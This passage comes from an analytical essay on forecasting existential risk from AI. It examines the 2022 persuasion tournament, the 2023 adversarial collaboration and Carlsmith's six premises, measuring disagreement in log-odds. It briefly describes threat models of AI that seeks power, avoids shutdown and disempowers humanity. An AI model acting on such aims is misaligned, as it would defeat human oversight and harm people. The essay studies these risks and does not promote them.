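None of this was properly tested. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023), another large funder of AI safety work, ran a smaller successor contest with a total of $225,000 for six winning entries, less than half of one of the original $500,000 prizes. The questions were about AGI by 2043 and catastrophe from loss of control. After the May 31, 2023 deadline, Open Philanthropy chose the winners and promised to name them by the end of September.

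The successor offered a fixed number of prizes for "novel considerations" that could influence the funder's views, so an essay could win without moving anybody's probability past a set threshold. That was probably a sensible way to get good essays. But it removed the most interesting part of the original plan, because the prizes could no longer show whether a major funder had changed its mind.

### Five tests for meaningful convergence

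The theorems require a common prior, which is too strict a condition for convergence, and they count estimates within a fixed number of percentage points as agreement, which is too lenient. I suggest five tests that are more practical for the disagreement about AI risk.

Convergence should mean that the gap shrinks in both log-odds and percentage points. If the skeptic moves from 0.12% to 2% and the concerned participant from 20% to 40%, the gap falls from 23 decibans to 15 but nearly doubles in percentage points, from 20 to 38. If they moved to 1% and 10% instead, the gap would fall to about 10 decibans and 9 percentage points, which is much better evidence that they are converging. The Future Fund's thresholds suggest that a change of less than about 4 decibans is too small to matter much.

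Convergence should show up in individual estimates, not only in the median. Imagine eleven skeptics, with five at 0.01%, one at 0.12% and five at 1%. If the one at 0.12% moves to 1%, the median rises to 1% even though the other ten haven't changed their minds. If the lowest five all move to 0.1% instead, the median stays at 0.12% even though five people have raised their estimates tenfold. Researchers can avoid both problems by publishing each person's initial and final estimates.

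A narrower gap should count as convergence only if arguments or evidence caused it. The gap can also shrink because the most extreme people drop out, participants are tired and want to finish, or people defer to the other side. Having a comparison group answer the questions twice without debate, and asking the participants again some months later, would help to separate these causes. Deference is the hardest to judge, since another person's opinion is also evidence. It should count if someone can say what they think the other person has noticed, but not if they just move to the midpoint between the two estimates.

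The two sides should agree on what would change their minds. They could do this while still at 0.12% and 20%, if they named the same future observations and roughly how far each would move their estimates. The limit on expected movement is a useful check on these predictions. If a skeptic at 0.1% gives an event a 30% chance and says it would raise their estimate to 1%, the numbers are inconsistent, because a 30% chance of reaching 1% implies a current estimate of at least 0.3%. Either 0.1% is too low, the event is less likely than they say, or it would raise their estimate by less than they say.

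Finally, they should agree on what to do. The median skeptic and the median concerned participant should already agree on measures that require little sacrifice, and they could go on agreeing about these for decades without their estimates getting any closer. To agree on a measure that requires a large sacrifice, one of them would have to cross the probability threshold at which it seems worthwhile. People who care mainly about policy might reasonably put this test first. I would still want the other tests, because a policy agreement between people who expect very different futures may break down the first time something surprises them.

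## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 participants estimated the chances of various global disasters and argued about their estimates in teams. The setup resembled that of Aumann's theorem, but with real people instead of ideal reasoners.

The project began partly because the existing risk estimates had little support. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own estimates of the risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that people often cited this table, although it was one person's opinion on several fields. Karger and Philip Tetlock wanted estimates from a large group answering identical questions. Karger also hoped that people who thought about the questions together would move closer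 to agreement.

### How the tournament worked

About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The selected experts specialized in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. There were more experts on AI than on climate change because more of the questions concerned AI. Only about ten specialized in nuclear war.

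The organizers spent about six months defining the events. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and "catastrophe" meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. Participants estimated the chances of both by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They each also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024.

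Participants first made forecasts on their own, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, as Matt Clancy describes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Next, the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them in writing, which produced more than five million words.

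It is difficult to pay people for accurate forecasts about extinction by 2100, because the outcome may not be known for decades and nobody would be left to pay if extinction occurred. The organizers set money aside for the most accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. To reward persuasion, they paid participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. On the long-term questions, participants could earn money by predicting what superforecasters and experts would say, but not for their own probabilities of extinction, which are the figures the organizers mainly report.

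The participants weren't a random sample of experts and superforecasters. Karger thinks some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they preferred to work on reducing the risks. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions wouldn't be fun. If the tournament lost people at both extremes, the true gap between the two groups could be wider than the tournament measured.

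### The final estimates

These are the two groups' final median forecasts for events by 2100. "Experts" means specialists in the risk concerned, or all experts where the cause is "any".

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Gap in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.62 | 9.1 |
| Extinction, nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.48 | 8.7 |
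| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 8.0 |
| Catastrophe, AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.87 | 8.0 |
| Catastrophe, nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 4 | 3.2 |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 4.0 |

The experts gave higher numbers in every row, but they weren't more pessimistic about everything. Both groups gave about 0.004% for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, for which we have a long record. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, found both groups' answers about natural pandemics sensible too. Centuries of data suggest about a 20% chance of a severe one by 2100, before allowing for better medicine. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, a gap of 3.2 decibans.

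The Institute's announcement says that the groups were "furthest apart (in percentage point terms)" on AI and most similar on nuclear war. Log-odds give the same ranking for catastrophes, with a gap of 8.0 decibans for AI and 3.2 for nuclear war.

For extinction, the gap for AI is more than five times the gap for nuclear war in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds, at 9.1 and 8.7 decibans. With only about ten nuclear specialists, one or two different answers could have reversed the log-odds order.

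Measured in log-odds, the gap between experts and superforecasters was probably larger for engineered pathogens than for AI. The median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100, so the gap was larger if the experts' median was above 0.08%. That threshold is only about a seventh of the nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear war, and in *The Precipice*, Ord had put the existential risk from engineered pathogens at thirty times that from nuclear war. If the experts had rated the two risks equally, at 0.55%, their gap with the superforecasters on pathogens would have been 17 decibans, but still only about half a percentage point, far smaller than the gap on AI.

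The comparison is a little unfair, though, because participants didn't debate the pathogen estimates the way they debated the AI ones. According to Grilo's *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the organizers left extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that the disagreement isn't only about AI. Karger says this may be because some people see the world as generally fragile and others as resilient, or because some expect advanced AI to make the other dangers worse. If the first explanation is right, a debate about AI alone would leave much of the disagreement unaddressed.

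### How far the groups moved

For extinction from AI, Karger gave 80,000 Hours the medians from the first stage, when everyone worked alone, as well as the final ones:

| | First stage | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | down 3.1 decibans |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | down 1.2 decibans |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 | down by half |
| Gap in decibans | 11.0 | 9.1 | down by less than a fifth |

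The gap between the experts and the superforecasters hardly narrowed in log-odds, though the result looks like a success in percentage points. The experts began with odds about 13 times the superforecasters' and ended with odds about 8 times theirs. That is a change of 2 decibans, well short of the roughly 4 that would matter much.

Both medians fell, so the superforecasters moved away from the experts. If the experts' median had fallen by only 1.2 decibans, as the superforecasters' did, it would have ended at 4.6%. The gap would then have shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 4.2 with no convergence in log-odds. That reduction accounts for more than two-fifths of the apparent convergence.

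The remaining change may not have come from persuasion. Karger notes that AI safety was getting more attention at the time, which might have reassured the experts. The difference is statistically significant by the usual test, but only if we treat the forecasts as independent, and the participants had spent months reading each other's comments.

Many participants also dropped out, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters according to a reader of the Institute's announcement. Karger calls this a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He considers it less of a problem for the final estimates, because the people who stayed barely changed theirs and those who left probably wouldn't have changed theirs much either. For a later study of nuclear risk, the Institute decided to survey 100 experts instead of trying to keep them in an online discussion for four months.

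### Predicting what other people would say

Some evidence supports the tournament's payments for predicting other people's answers. In an earlier experiment, Karger and several colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups, who all answered short-term forecasting questions. One group had no reward for accuracy, one earned money for being right, and one earned money for guessing what superforecasters would say. The two groups with rewards did about equally well, and both did better than the group without one. Trying to guess a good forecaster's answer apparently makes people work harder on their own answers, at least when the question resolves soon.

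In the tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

This result is some evidence that the lower numbers are more accurate. Someone who can predict what both sides will say has at least understood their positions, and forecasters with that skill also tend to do better on short-term questions. But there is another explanation for the result.

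Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. People often assume that others think as they do. If two participants did this so completely that each entered their own estimate as a prediction of the superforecasters' 0.38%, one at 20% would miss by nearly 20 percentage points and one at 1 in a million by less than 0.4. The second would seem to understand superforecasters far better, though neither had given them any thought. In log-odds, the second would do worse, missing by 36 decibans compared with 18 for the first. How much this matters depends on how the organizers scored the predictions, but a rule based on plain probabilities would favor people with low estimates.

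Knowing what people believe about AI is different from knowing about AI. A researcher who had noticed a real danger that everyone else had missed could still correctly predict that everyone else would give a low estimate of the risk. Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't settle who is right about the risk either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

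### Why so few people changed their minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) describes the lack of convergence as the tournament's most puzzling scientific question. Limits on how far a rational person can expect to move explain part of this. A superforecaster who starts at 0.5% can give at most a one in six chance to ever reaching 3%, so most superforecasters should have stayed well below the experts. The experts had much more room to come down, and they came down further.

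Many participants blame the format. Damien Laird has had plenty of conversations where both people learned something and changed their views, but isn't sure any took place in a comment thread, where replies arrive hours or days later. Laird kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. Another participant wrote in a comment on the announcement that they spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about a pandemic. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten most of their reasoning. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames".

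Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought the organizers had spread the persuasion over too many questions. There were 59, and the organizers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would rather have spent the time on a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

Karger read the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one exchange, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the two got no further. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

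Limited engagement surely added to the disagreement, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. The Institute reports that even among the most active participants, few changed their minds. Karger also points out that critics can make this complaint about any study, since participants could always have spent longer. The 2023 follow-up covered only AI and gave participants much more time on it, but the two sides still ended far apart.

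McCluskey also complained that none of the experts seemed to know much about machine learning. McCluskey felt as well informed about AI risk as any of the experts on the same team, though that team was only a small part of the tournament. The experts' lack of knowledge would explain why the superforecasters didn't defer to them. But it would also weaken the case for believing the experts' 3% estimate, so it gives little support to people who think the superforecasters were too complacent.

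Alexander suspects that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before. Even a smart person may not be able to absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covers a dozen other questions. McCluskey describes a partial success with one participant, who thought it was deeply mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the problem began to look solvable. The participant probably had other similar objections that the two never discussed.

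If the superforecasters were hearing strong arguments for the first time, however, we would expect their estimates to rise at least a little, but their median fell. Either they never heard the best arguments, or they heard them and weren't impressed. McCluskey's experience gives some support to both explanations. Many superforecasters saw the recent progress in AI as the latest round of hype. McCluskey had almost forgotten that intelligent people thought this and wasn't ready with an answer.

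The incentives were also weak on the most important questions. The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving to 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. Survival would therefore favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03, about a tenth of a deciban. Extinction would favor the experts by a factor of eight, but no one would be alive to receive a reward. Karger and colleagues had warned in their 2022 paper, a few months before the tournament began, that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

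The 2025 paper uses this problem to explain the lack of convergence. It argues that the result would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal Bayesians weighing weak evidence about the distant future, but is less so if they were ordinary people who looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the results were less likely to embarrass them. As evidence, it notes that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not about the short term.

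That evidence is suggestive, but it fits another explanation just as well. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable than people would also make ordinary predictions for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The incentive explanation should also apply equally to the superforecasters, whose low estimates carried just as little risk of embarrassment. Alexander doubts that incentives made much difference, because he thinks that at some point we have to trust that reasonable people with good records are giving their honest opinions.

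Alexander's reaction shows how hard it is to know how far to move toward someone else's estimate. Before the results came out, Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After considering that dozens of experts and superforecasters had given estimates between 0.3% and 5%, Alexander lowered this to 20–25%. That is a change of about 2 to 3 decibans, roughly as much as the AI experts moved in four months. Alexander joked about following the example of the participants, who had also carried on after learning that the other group disagreed with them by an order of magnitude.

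### Where both groups would spend the money

Karger has wondered whether the tournament focused on the wrong thing, since people who disagree about a probability may still want the same policies. There is some evidence that they do. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a budget of $50 billion in a world that so far spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share in every case but one. The exception was in the later survey, when the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk than to AI.

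This is less strange than it may look, because the superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They thought AI only about half as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, which may be why nuclear risk came first in the one exception. The extra money and researchers raise the separate question of which risk is most neglected now, and a superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% could easily agree on that with an expert who puts it at 3%.

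Other decisions are more sensitive to the gap. Clancy's report weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the chance that it leads to a biological catastrophe, and treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available guide to that danger. The results depend heavily on whether one uses the experts' numbers or the superforecasters'. Karger advises trying both in such cases. If both lead to the same conclusion, it doesn't matter much which group is right, but nobody should be very confident in a conclusion that changes with the numbers used.

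## The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Critics blamed the tournament's result on shallow discussions, too many questions and the wrong experts. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study, partly to test these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to settle in advance what evidence should change each side's views.

### Who took part and what they did

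Rosenberg and colleagues recruited the 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and they had stood out for explaining their forecasts well and being cooperative. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organizers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely. They expected these participants to put the risk above 10%. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public records on short-term forecasts, so forecasting skill did not fully separate the two groups.

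Participants earned an hourly rate for up to ten hours a week. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Most of the discussion was on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group, the kind of conversation that Damien Laird had missed in the tournament. The pair had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers might change their estimates. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls.

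The researchers also gave the skeptics extra preparation, asking them to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most skeptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy. The report describes no equivalent preparation on the arguments against concern, so the arguments for concern were probably presented more thoroughly.

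### Whether each side understood the other

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They found that the arguments each group gave for its own side were similar to those the other group gave for that side. Both groups listed the skeptics' points that extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Both also listed the concerned group's points that AI is advancing quickly, that nobody knows how to make it reliably pursue the goals we intend, and that competition makes developers careless.

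One skeptic wrote in character as a concerned participant: "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding, the risk-skeptic team has provided no convincing argument". The missing argument was about instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AIs with very different goals.

This is decent evidence that the skeptics had absorbed the case for concern, but the researchers judged the similarity themselves, and the lists have gaps. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the skeptics' version left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival would require many things to go right. The omission is notable because the skeptics' favorite argument has the same form. Each side thinks the future the other expects depends on a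 long chain of unlikely events.

The skeptics argued that there is little evidence AIs would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon for AI capable of killing everyone. The concerned group's version of the skeptics' case also had gaps, as it didn't list either argument separately, though a few individual answers came close. These omissions matter because Rosenberg and colleagues consider AI's goals and the speed of its development two of the main sources of the disagreement.

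Seven of the eleven skeptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the skeptics. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them. The researchers accept that people may be able to summarize an argument without understanding it deeply, and that deeper understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

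### How far the estimates moved

The median skeptic started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. The gap between these medians narrowed by very different amounts on the three scales:

| Measure of the gap | Start | End | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 24.90 | 19.88 | 20% |
| Log-odds, in decibans | 25.2 | 23.2 | 8% |
| Symmetric divergence (base ten) | 0.63 | 0.46 | 27% |

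These are calculations from the medians, not results that Rosenberg and colleagues report. Symmetric divergence shrinks the most because it combines the other two gaps.

The researchers describe the change as "mild convergence". The gap between the groups narrowed by 2 decibans in log-odds, about as little as in the tournament. In percentage points, nearly all of the narrowing came from the concerned group, whose estimate fell by 5 points while the skeptics' rose by 0.02, but the skeptics accounted for about two-fifths of the narrowing in decibans.

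Even this modest result depends on two people. The median participant in the concerned group moved from 25% to 20%, and one skeptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. If both had kept their original estimates, neither group's median would have changed, even though 14 other people changed their numbers.

Other averages produce different results. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, moving away from the concerned group's mean, which fell from 28.4% to 23.8%. The gap between the means shrank by about a sixth in percentage points but by less than half a deciban. If we average the log-odds within each group instead, the gap narrows by 5.4 decibans, but half of that comes from one skeptic who had mistyped their first estimate.

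### Why people changed their estimates

Sixteen of the 22 participants finished with a different number:

| Group | First estimate | Final estimate | Change in decibans | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 55% | −1.8 | AI might take over without causing extinction |
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | −5.4 | Growing public awareness of the risk |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | −1.2 | Relevant people took the risk more seriously than expected |
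| Concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | −1.5 | Early humans' record of wiping out related species looked less bleak |
| Concerned | 21% | 18% | −0.8 | Had left regulation out of the first estimate |
| Concerned | 4% | 2.4% | −2.3 | None |
| Skeptic | 3% | 2% | −1.8 | Regulation might make AI progress stagnate |
| Skeptic | 1.5% | 1% | −1.8 | Consistency with another answer |
| Skeptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | +4.4 | Danger during the handover of power from humans to AI |
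| Skeptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | −3.0 | Had been hedging upward |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.12% | +0.8 | Uncertainty about how AI will develop |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | +3.0 | The definition covered more than they first thought |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | −7.0 | None for the fall |
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 0.07% | +1.5 | 77 years is a long time |
| Skeptic | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | +20 | Expected to raise the estimate later anyway |
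| Skeptic | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | +30 | Typing mistake |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their risk estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy responses rather than anything they had heard in the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to react. These three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points in total reductions across the group, and one of them made the only reduction of more than 4 decibans.

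Another 10 points came from the participant who went from 65% to 55%. This person credited the forum discussions for the change but was hardly less worried. They now gave a 10% chance to an AI takeover that left some humans alive, which the study didn't count as an existential catastrophe.

The skeptics were reading the same news about policy. If the median skeptic had found it as reassuring as the median concerned participant did, their estimate would have fallen from 0.10% to 0.075%. The gap would still have narrowed by 20% in percentage points but stayed the same in log-odds. So the 20% figure is not evidence that the debate achieved anything.

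News and debate can't be perfectly separated, though. The participant who went from 21% to 18% is one of the three, but they said they had thought harder about regulation, which they had mostly left out of their original model. Eight weeks of questions about AI policy may well have prompted that.

Excluding the typing mistake, five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. On a call, one skeptic whose forecast was 1 in 100 million said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realized that this made their current forecast too low. They raised it to 1 in 10 million and later to 1 in a million, the second time "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

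Some of the other changes had little to do with arguments about AI. The skeptic who finished at 0.02% had first cut their estimate below that without explanation, then doubled it because most people's estimates were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". The skeptic who went from 3% to 2% had first raised their estimate after a discussion of instrumental convergence and after learning that someone else's estimate was higher than they had assumed. They kept thinking about the question after the study formally ended and persuaded themselves to lower their estimate again.

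### Whether the groups would have drifted together anyway

When researchers pick people for their extreme views, the groups can converge by chance. Imagine 100 people who are equally likely to put the risk at 2% or 10%, depending on their mood. We put everyone who says 2% today in one group and everyone who says 10% in another. If we ask them again next month, each group will average about 6%, and the eight-point gap will have vanished without any debate. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

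The study is partly protected against regression to the mean because the researchers didn't use the first estimates in the table to form the groups. They chose the skeptics by their 2022 forecasts and the concerned participants largely by recommendation, then asked everyone for new estimates. Much of the regression had probably happened by then. Three of the concerned participants started at 10% or lower, though the researchers had expected more than 10%. Two skeptics started above 1%, but this may be because the question now covered the collapse of civilization as well as extinction.

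Some of the later changes still fit the pattern. The two concerned participants with the highest estimates had the largest falls in percentage points, the two skeptics with the highest estimates also lowered theirs, and the skeptics with the lowest estimates raised theirs. But we would see the same changes if people looked at everyone else's numbers and deferred a little. Pure chance is a poor explanation for the concerned group's changes, since six independent changes would all go the same way only one time in 32. However, six people reading the same headlines don't change their estimates independently. The study had no comparison group that could settle the matter.

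### Whether the skeptics' refusal to move counts against the arguments

Adversarial collaborations commonly end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether they or their adversary had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

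David Mathers, a forecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament, nevertheless thinks this result counts heavily against the concerned group. In comments on the Institute's post, Mathers argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one of them can't move a group of smart people with good forecasting records, that is an extremely strong sign that it is wrong too. Mathers would have felt quite differently if the skeptics had all risen to 1% or 2%.

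Mathers also thinks the concerned have more reason to be biased. If they are right, they are some of the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster has little to lose by raising their estimate to 2% or 3%.

Lawsen replied that the superforecasters had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several of the concerned participants had records as good or better. Mathers accepted that forecasting AI catastrophe is a very different problem, and claimed only that an argument with many steps ought to persuade careful outsiders unless it relies on technical knowledge they lack.

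In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one of the study's participants raised a more basic objection. The researchers had picked these superforecasters because they gave low estimates, so failing to convince them is very different evidence from failing to convince superforecasters chosen at random. One of the two domain experts in the skeptic group replied that the result is still informative, because the skeptics could have raised their low estimates by a few points if the debate had exposed holes in their thinking.

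Both are right, but the result is probably weak evidence. It counts against the arguments only to the extent that good arguments would have changed these particular people's minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of committed skeptics would keep their views 95% of the time if the arguments were bad and 80% of the time if they were good. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, less than one deciban. If randomly chosen superforecasters would keep their views 95% of the time after bad arguments but only 40% after good ones, the ratio is 2.4, or nearly 4 decibans.

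Also, because the skeptics started so low, few of them could expect their estimates to rise much. For the nine who started below 1%, the upper limits on the chance of ever reaching 1% add up to 1.45, so on average at most 1.45 of them would reach it. One of the nine finished above 1%, rising from 0.4% to 1.1%. Nine perfectly open-minded people with the same starting estimates might have produced a similar result. The result is still weak evidence, because someone who finds the arguments compelling would have expected more movement.

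A commenter on Mathers's side conceded the point about selection but cited the earlier tournament. Nobody had chosen those superforecasters for their views on AI, and Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially moved the other there either. The commenter concluded that an ordinary group in good conditions would probably have largely kept their views too, since a fairly ordinary group had done so in poor conditions and a more skeptical group had done so in good ones.

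That is a reasonable guess, but the second study isn't an independent check on the first. The skeptics had already taken part in the tournament, and the researchers selected only people whose forecasts there were below 1%. This excluded any superforecaster whom the 2022 discussions had moved above that level. Giving randomly chosen superforecasters 80 hours and the same calls would be much more informative.

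If failing to persuade committed opponents counts against the case for doom, it also counts against the case for safety. The concerned participants, whom the researchers had also selected for their views, heard the skeptics' best case for eight weeks, and hardly any of them said it had reassured them.

### Newcomers at a public event

Everyone in the 2023 study had already thought about AI risk. People new to the subject seem to change their views more easily, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The event took place at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to Soares for 35 minutes, and the audience had another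 13.

Before and after, attendees estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies can develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, with 29 people raising their estimates and 6 lowering them.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in percentage points |
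|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. The most likely explanation is that an argument gives people new information only the first time they hear it. That would also help explain why another eight weeks did so little to change the estimates of people who had spent months on the subject in 2022.

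The Harvard result fits less well with Scott Alexander's suspicion that many people in the tournament were newcomers too, since the superforecasters' median fell.

However, this was one evening with a self-selected audience, whose median estimate was around 50% before anyone spoke. The speaker co-wrote the study, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to give higher answers, even anonymously. The "experts" rated their own expertise, and the fall in their average comes from only two people. A talk by a persuasive skeptic might have moved the newcomers as far in the other direction.

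The newcomers' 12-point rise is also less impressive in log-odds. Starting from about 50%, it amounts to roughly 2 decibans, which would take the median skeptic of 2023 from 0.10% to only 0.16%.

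## How premises, dates and definitions produce the gap

Several ordinary disagreements can multiply into a gap as large as that between one side's 0.12% and the other's 20%. The size of the gap also depends on the deadline and on what counts as a catastrophe.

### How six premises multiply

Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to come true. Let p₁ be the probability of the first, p₂ the probability of the second if the first is true, and so on. Then:

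risk = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

log(risk) = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄ + log p₅ + log p₆

If an argument has six premises, a person who gives each one 80% ends up with a risk of 26%, and a person who gives each one 30% ends up with 0.07%. They differ by a factor of only 2.7 on each premise but about 360 on the conclusion. Because the logarithm of the risk is the sum of the logarithms of the premises' probabilities, we can calculate how much each premise adds to the gap. Here each adds 0.43 orders of magnitude, for a total of 2.6.

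Someone who gives each of the six premises a probability of about 76% arrives at 20%, while someone who gives each about 33% arrives at 0.12%. Two people could therefore be as far apart as the median skeptic and the median concerned participant just because one finds the six premises probably true and the other finds them probably false.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

The best-known argument of this form is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true, and a deadline of 2070. Multiplying their probabilities gave about 5%, though by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

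Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and published twelve of the reviews. The reviewers' overall estimates ran from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares. Two less extreme reviewers are more useful for seeing how the multiplication works. Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate was 0.5%. Eli Lifland's was 30%, and Lifland explains some of the reasons in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

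Later, the forecasting company Good Judgment recruited superforecasters to answer the same questions. Carlsmith (2023) reports their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Aschenbrenner | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is feasible to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% | 25% | 80% |
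| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed AI seeks power and does, say, over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 90% | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 20% | 5% |
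| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 50% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Lifland's product is 58 times Aschenbrenner's, though they differ by at most a factor of four on any single premise. They differ most on disempowerment, but even if they agreed on that premise, Lifland's product would still be 14 times Aschenbrenner's.

Thorstad gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two answers account for more than four-fifths of the gap between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's, so someone trying to change Thorstad's mind would do best to focus on them.

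The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to all of the first three premises. Taken together, their answers make it twice as likely as his do that people will have both strong reasons to build powerful AI and great difficulty making it safe. The superforecasters' medians imply a 10% chance that power-seeking AI will cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to the 14% implied by Carlsmith's probabilities.

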